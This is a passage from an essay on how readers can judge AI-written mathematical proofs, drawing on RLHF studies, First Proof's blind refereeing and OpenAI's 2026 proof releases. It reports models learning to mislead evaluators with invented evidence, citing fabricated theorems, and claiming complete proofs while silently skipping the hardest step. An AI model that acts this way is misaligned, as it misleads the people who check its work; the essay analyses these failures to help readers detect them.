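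The reasons they gave suggest that triage failed. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and some switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the evidence the model made up was more convincing. Evaluators of programs had often looked first for a few familiar kinds of mistake. The trained model made fewer of those, but its wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

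A later critique gives good reason to doubt the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages short, leaving too little information to answer the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

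Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup, and they saw no sign that the model gained reward at the expense of correctness. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original setup had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, though they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

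The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting inputs short is common, and that they withheld the passage on purpose because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the 2024 paper never mentioned this choice, and that it undermines the paper's claim to have studied ordinary training.

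The critics seem to be right about ordinary training. For proofs, though, the disputed choice to use a reward model that was not given the passage may be the most relevant part of the experiment, because a grader with an hour for a 60-page argument is in much the same position. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training favours persuasion when the grader can't tell whether the answer is right, and correctness when the grader can. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that a model they trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

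*Machine Bullshit* (2025) broadly supports this finding with a different method. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about marketplaces, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and true but misleading statements. Neither study looked at proofs, so their results apply to mathematics only by analogy.

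### Odorless proofs

A proof can also have a good smell. Klowden and Tao say that part of this is the sense of a story, in which the reader learns how the hypotheses lead to the conclusion, which parts are new or surprising, and which are routine. Such a story is also some evidence that the proof is correct. One wrong sign can ruin a long calculation, but if the strategy is clear and resembles others that have worked, the author can probably fix the proof.

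Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could write proofs that look like good human ones, and even pass a computer's check, but give the reader surprisingly little insight. Such a proof may be entirely correct, unlike a fluent proof with a fatal error, but a reader who has only the prose may find the two hard to tell apart because both lack obvious warning signs and a clear narrative. Klowden and Tao mention AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to olympiad problems in 2024 passed formal verification despite many redundant or inexplicable steps.

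Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, expects more of this, because the most important reward in training comes from a proof checker, which gives the same verdict whether or not a proof is legible. Developers could also reward legibility. His main example is OpenAI's proof, released on 8 September 2026, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. It had 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said they had read all of it.

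Using AI doesn't have to remove the story. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had used AI to work on the same problem, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

Human proofs also show signs of how their authors found them. Tao made this point on 8 November 2025 in *Discussion*, a thread Buzzard had started on a forum for Lean users. Mathematicians try strategies, fail and compare their work with earlier papers, and some of what they learn shows up in the order of the argument or a change of notation. Emily Riehl added that a human proof has more evidence behind it than appears in the paper, and she thinks this makes such proofs more reliable than their text suggests.

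Tao calls these traces "natural friction" in his essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (18 August 2026). Readers can tell where the author had trouble, and so where to slow down, from an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that has clearly been redrafted several times. Polishing a proof with AI can remove this friction along with the typos, making hard steps look as easy as routine ones. Tao also finds that AI writing very often dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the newest part of an argument, or even obscures it. Readers who take emphasis as a guide to difficulty would then look for the hard steps in the wrong places.

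A model could presumably learn to add apologetic remarks, but they would help only if they appeared at the steps that had given it trouble. Logs kept outside the proof may be a better record of those steps. In the same thread, Eric Vergo, a former engineer, pointed out that a model working with Lean leaves logs of every attempt, error message and change of strategy, while people forget and wipe their blackboards. Tao agreed that such traces could be valuable, and had found some of them more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow answered that recording every failed attempt can make a proof harder to follow. Readers of the finished paper usually don't have the logs, and Tao's essay describes current AI tools as quite opaque about how they solve problems.

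AI proofs have a recognizable style. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the results each proof cited with those cited in a standard English edition. About 40% of the citations in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in the human text. When Opus proved the same proposition twice, about 68% of the results cited in either proof appeared in both. The same measure of overlap between one of its proofs and the human text was about 37%. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

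This style can mislead readers who rely on habits formed by reading human papers. Aaronson took it as a bad sign when a paper spends a lot of space on standard material and doesn't build on earlier work. The models in this experiment did something similar in correct proofs. Li and colleagues studied only ancient mathematics and compared the models with one human text, so modern proofs may differ.

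### A model's own track record

The author's record may still help readers judge whether a proof is correct, even if the writing no longer does. A model can attempt thousands of problems in a week, so it could build up a longer record than any person. In Bayes' rule, a good record raises the starting probability, P(correct), and the 95% example shows how much this can matter.

Kontorovich doesn't think this is enough. He imagines a system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and says he would not rely on it. He would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might still miss it. The usual signals wouldn't help, because all the papers come from the same source. He wouldn't rely on a system with 99.999% accuracy either, and would rather have ten papers a year with formally verified proofs.

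That seems too strict. Human papers contain errors too, as he acknowledges, and anyone who only wants to know whether one theorem is true has good reason to believe a source that is right 99% of the time. His argument is stronger for mathematicians who build on many results at once. If a proof depended on 100 such papers and their errors were independent, the chance that all were correct would be about 37%. Readers can use a source's track record to judge how far to trust a batch of its proofs, but not to work out which ones to doubt.

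Tao also notes in the August essay that companies and users announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts a result took or how much people helped. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, cautions that its successes do not measure how reliable the model's raw output is, because people chose the problems and then verified and repaired the proofs.

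A track record on one kind of problem is also a poor guide to performance on another. In the Euclid experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 made 26 errors in 1,395 proofs, or just under 2%. On the research problems of IMProofBench, the same model made logical errors in 40% of its answers. The two projects used different graders and standards, so the comparison is rough, but a reader who applied the first figure to research problems would have badly underestimated how often the model makes errors. A person's track record is also specific to a field, but people usually know when they are working outside their own.

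The Euclid results give the reader two useful signals of error that don't depend on how well a proof reads. The first is the difficulty of the proposition. The propositions the model failed on were harder than average, with human proofs averaging 755 words, compared with 387 for those where it found a valid but different route. The second is disagreement between independent attempts. The model didn't fail on any proposition in all three runs, so comparing attempts might have exposed some of the errors.

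A model's track record would be most useful if outsiders measured it on fresh problems similar to the one in question, with the same model and the same amount of human help. Readers could then learn more from it than from a human author's reputation. But each new model needs a new record. In the Euclid experiment, an automatic check found no errors by the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so Opus 4.6's record would have understated their reliability.

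### Models that admit gaps

Newer models may also be more willing to say which steps they haven't proved. If so, their stated confidence could become informative again, as it is with honest human authors. The blind refereeing experiments of 2026 are relevant to how often models do this. Higher accuracy, as in the Euclid results, does not by itself make confidence informative, because a model can make fewer errors and still state the remaining ones with full confidence.

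An admission of this kind helps only where the model has detected the problem. Suppose that, in the invented example, the model flags a gap in half of its 700 wrong manuscripts and a harmless one in 5% of its 300 correct ones. Of the 635 manuscripts without a flag, 285 (45%) are correct. Flags are a much better guide than polish was, and they also show the reader where to start. But for 90% of the unflagged manuscripts to be correct, the model would have to flag more than 95% of the wrong ones.

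## What blind refereeing of AI proofs found

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tested AI systems on real problems and asked specialists to referee the results. In its second batch, published on 10 June 2026, four systems tried to solve ten problems whose solutions nobody had published. According to Nature, this was the first test in which mathematicians formally graded answers to research-level problems that were absent from the training data. The first batch, in February, was an informal trial without grades.

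### How the second batch worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and could solve in at most eight pages. The contributors also wrote down in advance how their proofs worked and how hard they thought the problems were. The organizers first tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten, so the set leans towards problems that were hard for AI.

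Each system then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine its work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from UCLA both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Technical faults corrupted part of Momus's run and left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

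Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. At least two of them reported on each solution. The referees knew that every author was an AI system, but each solution was identified only by an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, which hid the system's track record.

The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If a solution had a mathematical error or gap, the organizers told referees to ask for minor revisions if they were confident that a specialist could fix the problem without the fix needing review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule makes it possible to compare the grades with the referees' comments on style.

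The editors turned the reports into one verdict for each solution.

| Problem | A: ProofCouncil | B: UCLA | C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | D: Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
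| 5. Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

Five solutions were essentially flawless, 12 needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. If the first two grades count as a pass, 17 of the 39 passed, or 44%. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Momus on one.

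The referees agreed closely with each other. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their individual recommendations. They disagreed about whether a solution should pass only on the UCLA answer to Problem 7, for which two wanted minor revisions and one wanted major ones. But the referees worked in the same building and could ask each other mathematical questions. Several reports also compare a solution with the contributor's own, so at least some referees had a correct proof to check against, which journal referees seldom have. Their agreement also doesn't show that they caught every error.

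### Sources that did not support the proof

Some of the 22 failures were easy to recognize. In its answers to Problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove a false statement. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one requested in Problem 4, and did not answer the question in Problem 10.

The more worrying failures looked like complete proofs. In eight of the 22, going by the editors' summaries, the decisive flaw was where the proof relied on something outside itself, such as a cited theorem or a definition. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the ones before could miss such a flaw.

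The clearest case is 4C. Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another. The maps may not increase the area of any surface, and the task is to show that this restricts the side lengths of the boxes. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the claim and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof easily derived the claim from the invented theorem.

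The borrowed result in 3B was false. Problem 3 can be described as a game in which a player splits a prize into shares and tosses a biased coin for each one. The coin lands heads with probability *p*, and the player keeps the share if it does. On average the player keeps a fraction *p* of the prize. The problem asks for which values of *p* the chance of keeping at least that fraction is *p* or more, however the prize is divided.

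The UCLA harness based its answer on a lemma comparing uneven splits with even ones, which it presented as a consequence of published work. The cited sources do not seem to contain the lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. ChatGPT did something similar in 3C, where the referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture.

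One of Aaronson's ten signs, that an argument proves more than it should, would have helped here. Both answers tried to prove the inequality for every *p* up to 1/3. The contributors had proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that reaching 1/3 might be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil, the only system whose answer to this problem passed, proved the inequality only for particular values of *p* (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on).

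Problem 8 concerns certain geometric spaces built from matroids, which are abstract models of independence. The task is to determine whether a symmetry of a small family of these spaces extends to a much larger one. The contributors thought an AI system would probably guess the answer and construct the right map, but might struggle to verify that the map always produced valid spaces. In 8C, ChatGPT spent a long time on easy material. At the most important step, it wrote a vague paragraph, appealed to insufficient "standard arguments", and cited several important works unrelated to the claim.

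ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem, 8A, had a gap that was hard to classify. The proof needed a statement that ProofCouncil treated as known, but one source it cited proves only a special case and another is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They found some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

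Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. In 10D, Momus made up a definition of the property and cited a paper that appeared before anyone had defined it for algebras of this general kind. Correct reasoning from a wrong definition proves a different statement, just as defining a prime as an odd number would let one "prove" that 9 is prime.

### Everywhere and almost everywhere

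The flaw in 5C was harder to see. We can picture the equation in Problem 5 as describing the motion of a string whose ends are fixed at height zero. The string tends to smooth itself out, random kicks hit it at every point and every moment, and it gets an extra push wherever its height is exactly zero.

An invariant distribution is a way of choosing the string's initial shape at random so that its shape at every later time follows the same distribution. The question was whether the equation can have more than one such distribution. The contributors had taken four to five weeks to prove that it cannot.

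ChatGPT correctly showed that an invariant distribution exists. To rule out a second, it needed a property called absolute continuity, which means that if the known distribution gives a set of shapes probability zero, the moving string also has probability zero of being in that set (strictly, on average over future times). ChatGPT cited a result as guaranteeing this for every starting shape, but the result guarantees it only for almost every one.

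In probability theory, "almost every" means that the exceptions together have probability zero. For example, if you pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, with no part of the range favoured, the chance of picking exactly 1/2 is zero, so almost every number in the range is different from 1/2. In many arguments, such exceptions don't affect the conclusion.

But they can ruin a proof of uniqueness. For example, a counter might sit at some number between 0 and 1. At each step it jumps to a new random number in that range, unless it is at exactly 1/2, where it stays forever.

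1. Start the counter at a random number. It has no chance of starting at 1/2, so it jumps, and its new position is again random over the whole range. The uniform distribution, which favours no part of the range, is therefore invariant.
2. Start the counter at 1/2. It never moves, so "always at 1/2" is also an invariant distribution.

The counter therefore has two invariant distributions. From almost every starting point, its next position is uniformly random, so it avoids any set with probability zero under the uniform distribution. This is the exact condition that the source gave for the string, so that condition does not guarantee a unique invariant distribution.

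If the condition held from every starting point, the second distribution would be impossible. The counter could never be at 1/2 after a jump, so no invariant distribution could give 1/2 positive probability, and a counter that is never at 1/2 is uniformly distributed after one step. The difficulty comes only from the point 1/2, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution.

Similarly, a second invariant distribution for the string could be concentrated on a set of shapes that has probability zero under the first, and a theorem about almost every starting shape doesn't rule this out. ChatGPT dropped the word "almost" and so skipped the central difficulty of the problem.

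In 5C, ChatGPT rightly called this property the "key point". A referee who went straight there would have found a confident statement with a citation. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

ProofCouncil did the missing work in 5A by using a recent technique to estimate the effect of the extra push at height zero, then deriving absolute continuity from that estimate. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The proof was new, and one of its intermediate results was somewhat stronger than the corresponding one in the human solution.

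### Good writing and correct proofs

The second batch had no separate score for writing, so we can't calculate how closely writing quality correlated with correctness. The referees' remarks suggest that the correlation was weak for the three systems that relied on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

The referees found 8C "generally lucid and readable", although it lacked the most crucial step. They complained that 7B, the UCLA answer to a problem in topology, was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. One referee called it the most poorly written of the four answers and the "least like a mathematician". But its arguments were correct, given what the referees guessed "admissible" meant.

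All three referees judged 6B correct and complete, but one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another said 6C followed the human proof's strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Both proofs come close to the odorless proofs that worry Klowden and Tao. A reader who triaged by style might have trusted the flawed 8C over the correct 6B.

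Good writing and correctness sometimes went together. One referee thought 7A was the closest to what a mathematician would write, and it was essentially flawless. Two of Momus's failed solutions were badly written. 8D contained sentences the referees could not parse, and 9D referred to evaluating a "ring at a vector space". But Momus also wrote 7D, which passed even though it said that a fact "structurally mandates" an inequality. Bad writing was mostly a sign that a proof came from Momus, the weakest system, and it was a poor guide to which proofs by the other three were wrong.

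### Solutions that admitted a gap

Some of the failed solutions had clearly marked gaps. In 4A, ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The first half of its solution went beyond the existing literature, and the second reduced the problem to a complicated inequality that the referees did not find promising. A specialist could use the first half without being misled about the rest.

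Problem 5 gives the clearest comparison, because three systems failed at the same obstacle. The UCLA harness (5B) listed conditions that would imply uniqueness and stated that it had proved none of them. Momus (5D) disclosed its large gaps just as clearly. But ChatGPT (5C) claimed a complete and unconditional proof. Someone skimming the three would probably have picked 5C as the most promising, and only 5C could have misled them about whether the problem was solved.

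Momus also admitted that 2D was only a partial solution. It did the same at the start of 9D, but then wrote much of the rest as if the proof were complete. In total, five of the 22 failures contained a clear admission, and none of the passes did. Of the 34 solutions without one, 17 (50%) were correct, compared with 17 of all 39 (44%). An admission was therefore a very good sign that a proof was incomplete, but readers could infer little from its absence.

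The prompt may have discouraged ChatGPT from admitting gaps. OpenAI's instructions included "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", and the editors do not record ChatGPT admitting a gap in any of its five failed solutions. These solutions do not show what ChatGPT would have done if the prompt had allowed it to give up.

### Possible new warning signs

Referees repeatedly complained that the systems handled routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) quotes Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organizers, describing an odd "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail at the hard ones. In August, Tao made much the same complaint about AI writing. This pattern suggests that readers should decide which step ought to be hard before they start, then check how much space the proof gives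 it.

The sign is not decisive, though, since all four answers to Problem 7 passed despite giving more detail than necessary about standard facts and too little about some less standard arguments. It is also little help to readers who don't know the field well enough to predict which step will be hard.

Citations look more promising if wrong citations are separated from missing ones. The table sorts the 39 solutions by the problems the referees found. A solution with both a wrong citation and a missing one appears in the first row.

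| Citation problem | Solutions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source was wrong, irrelevant or invented | 13 | 3 |
| A relevant source was missing | 11 | 8 |
| Neither | 15 | 6 |

Fewer than a quarter of the solutions with a wrong citation passed, compared with more than half of the rest. The numbers are small, and the comparison is partly circular, because in several cases the wrong citation was the fatal error. Referees may also have checked citations more closely in proofs they already doubted.

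Missing citations were common in correct proofs. In 2A, ProofCouncil adapted a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line. It reused his terms and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The referees said a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human paper that did this. Copying without citation is a serious fault in scholarship, but copying a sound argument also makes a correct proof more likely.

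Quick mathematical tests also still work. On the first page of 4D, Momus stated two inequalities about the boxes in Guth's problem. One referee multiplied every side length by the same number *c*, which multiplied the left sides by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵. The problem covers boxes of every size, so choosing a very large or very small *c* can make such an inequality false, whichever way it points.

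A correct statement has to pass this test. One of the inequalities in the problem itself compares *R*₁*R*₂*R*₃*R*₄, the product of the first box's sides, with a constant times *S*₁*S*₂^½*S*₃^(3/2)*S*₄, where the *S*'s are the sides of the second box. The exponents add up to 4 on each side, so both sides grow by a factor of *c*⁴. The test takes a minute and doesn't depend on how well the proof reads, but passing it rules out only one kind of mistake.

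### Features of correct AI proofs

Some unusual features of AI proofs show only that an AI wrote them. In the Euclid experiment by Li and colleagues, nearly all the proofs were correct, so it gives some idea of which oddities are harmless. For each proposition, the models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) were given only the statement and the earlier results they could cite.

An AI judge compared every proof with the human text. Two human experts then reviewed all the Opus proofs that the judge had marked as wrong, and a sample of those it had classified as taking a different route. After Opus redid the faulty proofs, about 68% of its proofs followed the human argument at a different level of detail, 27% took a different valid route, and just under 5% cited exactly the same results.

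Going back to definitions and postulates made the AI proofs longer. The human proofs averaged 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable. Opus also cited results from further back in the *Elements*, on average 111 places earlier versus 86 in the human text. When it took a different route, nearly half of its extra citations were to results that the human proof relied on indirectly, so Opus was often rebuilding material that the human author had cited.

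Opus's proofs differed from the human ones more often on harder propositions, from 10% of those with the shortest human proofs to 69% of those with the longest. In First Proof, too, some of the best solutions, including 5A, departed from the human ones. A reader who distrusted every unfamiliar argument would therefore reject many correct proofs, especially of difficult results. The pattern also means that long routine passages are a warning only when a hard step nearby is missing.

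### The third batch

First Proof ran a third batch with ten new problems and published the results on 14 October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty reviewers again graded anonymized solutions, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong answers received negative scores, to encourage systems not to answer problems they could not solve.

The best systems had improved considerably. ProofCouncil, by then using GPT-6 Astra along with other models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Jiang and colleagues report that MerLean, another academic harness, solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none.

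These results make a system's record more useful than it was in June, but only for that system. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model for both ProofCouncil and MerLean, but ProofCouncil's total was nine out of ten and MerLean's was four. Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems in the long run would get at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time.

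Siege left five of the ten problems unanswered, solved three and failed on two. Its abstentions spared the referees five papers, but the two failures show that it did not always detect errors in its own proofs. The open-weight system faced the same penalties, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Penalties can lead a system to withhold a proof it has rated as doubtful, but they don't help when it has rated a flawed proof as correct.

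Exposition remained weak even when the mathematics was right. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions received negative average scores for exposition, but only one solution was wrong, so at least two of the badly written ones were correct. Citations had improved substantially. Reviewers considered them adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions but in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten, so at least three of GPT-6 Astra's correct solutions had inadequate citations.

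### Training against the signs

Developers can train models to avoid any sign of error that readers start to look for. Such a sign remains useful only if a model cannot remove it without fixing the proof.

The uneven level of detail seems the easiest to disguise. A model could learn to write three pages at the hard step whether or not they contain an argument, and readers who used length as a guide would then be worse off than before. Li and colleagues found that adjusting the prompt barely changed the related habit of building from first principles. They did not test training, but they suggest that fine-tuning on human proofs might work.

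Wrong citations are harder to hide with smoother writing. If a checker opens each source and compares its theorem with the one in the proof, a model that has invented a theorem must find a real source, prove the statement, admit the gap or substitute a false proof. A false proof would usually take longer to refute than a false citation. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, training likewise made the remaining errors harder to find.

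Style does not affect the result of a scaling test, but a model can run such tests on its own drafts. If it does, the errors that reach a reader will tend to be those that every quick test misses. A citation checker that confirmed only that the source and its theorem existed would have caught 4C but missed 5C, which cited a real theorem and omitted only the word "almost".

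## Errors that survived the first expert review

An error that passes every quick test stays in a proof until someone reads closely enough to find it. Two corrections in 2026 came quickly. In February, OpenAI published ten proofs, and within a week it gave up on one that it had thought was probably right. In October, it published 722 manuscripts and withdrew three the next day. The mathematicians who set the February problems already knew the answers, but nobody had an answer key for the October manuscripts.

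### From six likely proofs to five

The February problems were First Proof's first batch, an informal trial before the graded ones. The organizers themselves tested language models on the ten problems. Scientific American reports that the models gave a confident proof for every problem, but that only the proofs for Problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for Problem 9 turned out to exist already. A sketch of a proof for Problem 1 had also been archived from the website of Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist on the team, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

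OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems and posted all ten attempts on 14 February. It initially thought six were likely to be correct, those for Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. By 20 February, when it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it believed that its attempt at Problem 2 was wrong and that at least five attempts had "a high chance of being correct", while several others were still under review. OpenAI credited the organizers' official commentary and "further community analysis" for the change, but did not describe the flaw or name anyone who found it, so the post gives readers little help in spotting similar mistakes.

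The mistaken estimate therefore lasted six days at most, and probably less. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* appeared on 16 February and already used the lower number. Its headline also changed "a high chance of being correct" to "solved", a claim OpenAI had still not made four days later.

It isn't clear how much expert review the Problem 2 attempt received before it went public. OpenAI says it asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, but it doesn't say which proofs. An outside specialist may have read the attempt and missed the error, or only OpenAI's own staff may have judged it.

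The way OpenAI produced the attempts could also have let a convincing error through. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. They passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the attempt they judged best out of a few. Picking this way is risky when the person choosing can't fully check the proofs. Suppose every attempt at a problem is wrong, and each independently has a 20% chance of convincing the reader. The chance that at least one of four attempts convinces the reader is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. OpenAI acknowledged that its process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

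James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company was training the model to be more rigorous, so that it could think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". By his account, it first solved Problems 9 and 10, which the organizers' models had also solved, and then at least three more as training went on. That is real progress, but the model's confidence makes it easier to trust only if that confidence drops when the model is wrong.

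Close reading did not always settle whether a proof was correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia also attempted the ten First Proof problems, and the experts who assessed its proofs disagreed about one of them. The First Proof organizers remarked that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It is hard to say when an error in such a proof was discovered, because some competent readers may accept the proof long after others have rejected it.

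### What OpenAI released in October

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

The model had attempted more than 4,000 problems, so fewer than one attempt in ten led to a published result. In February, OpenAI had published every attempt, including those it did not think were right. The October selection presumably kept out many wrong proofs, but OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't describe how the company made the selection, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

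OpenAI warned in a notice that came with the files that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The notice is quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on theoretical computer science and some neighbouring fields. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figures. Of the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals, 300 had a Lean version of their main result. The other 419, or 58%, had no computer check of theirs. Even for the 300, someone still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the one in the paper, and Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done so.

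Publishing first and correcting later is normal for preprints. An OpenAI spokesperson described the company's process as iterative, like that for other research manuscripts, and said it corrects errors promptly when it can and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The remarks appear in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The comparison is partly fair, but the author of a human preprint has at least read it, and it is unclear whether anyone had read all 722 of the OpenAI papers.

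The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians who want to protect the subject from AI, condemned the release on 7 October. It called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) pointed out that the association speaks only for its members. He made fun of its complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" by imagining Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, but he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

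### One sign error and three papers

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them. One contained a sign error that invalidated one of its arguments and a construction that the other two relied on.

"Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", one of the three withdrawn papers, concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Its folder on GitHub is dated 18 September, so OpenAI seems to have had the manuscript for 18 days before the release. If so, the flaw lasted much longer inside the company than in public.

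A single wrong sign can ruin several papers. Suppose that paper A builds an object by dividing by a quantity, which must therefore never be zero. The quantity is *x*² − *y*², where *x* and *y* are positive numbers, but the author mistakenly calculates it as *x*² + *y*². The division then seems safe, because *x*² + *y*² is always positive. But the correct quantity is zero whenever *x* equals *y*, so in those cases the object may not exist.

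Papers B and C both start from the object constructed in paper A and prove theorems about it. Every later step may be correct, so a referee could check each inference in paper B and confirm that paper A contains the cited result without finding the error. This error is harder to catch than the invented theorem in First Proof's 4C, which a referee could expose by opening the source. Here the referee would also have to check the proof in paper A.

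Dependence of this kind also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 90 papers each have an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal error. On average 1.8 are wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 84%. Now suppose the papers form 30 groups of three, where two papers in each group rely on the first and only the first can introduce an error, again with a 2% chance. The average is still 1.8 wrong papers, because each error makes all three papers in its group wrong, but the chance of any error falls to 45%. Errors in linked papers therefore occur less often but affect more papers each time, and a small sample of papers is more likely to miss them.

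The order of reading also matters. In the second arrangement, checking the 30 papers that others rely on covers the source of every possible error, while reading 30 papers at random covers, on average, only ten of those papers. In practice, the dependent papers can contain errors of their own, but the papers they build on are still the best place to start. OpenAI seems to have recognized the problem, since some of its October revisions clarified the manuscripts' assumptions and dependencies.

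Errors spread through human papers in the same way, but usually more slowly. A mathematician who builds on someone else's theorem has often read the proof, tried the result on examples or heard a colleague explain it, so each new use is also a partial test. In the October release, the two further papers that used the construction came from the same model and appeared on the same day as the paper they relied on, so they were very weak evidence that the construction worked.

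On the other hand, publishing the papers together made them easier to withdraw together. OpenAI controlled all three and attached an explanation of the flaw to each. When a human-written theorem fails, the papers that depend on it may have a dozen authors, some of whom never hear about it.

The withdrawn proofs probably did little harm to later mathematics because they were public so briefly. The larger risk is to people who change their plans because of a claimed proof. Signal Desk describes grant proposals wiped out by the release and doctoral students who might suddenly lose their dissertation problems. If a student abandons a problem because a manuscript claims to solve it, and the proof then fails, the student has given up a problem that was still open and lost the months spent finding another topic.

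### How many errors might remain

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14, together 2.4% of the release. The share with wrong mathematics was smaller because, according to 金融界, some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, but others clarified assumptions or fixed one outdated citation. Even if all 17 were among the 422 manuscripts without a Lean version, they would be only 4% of that group.

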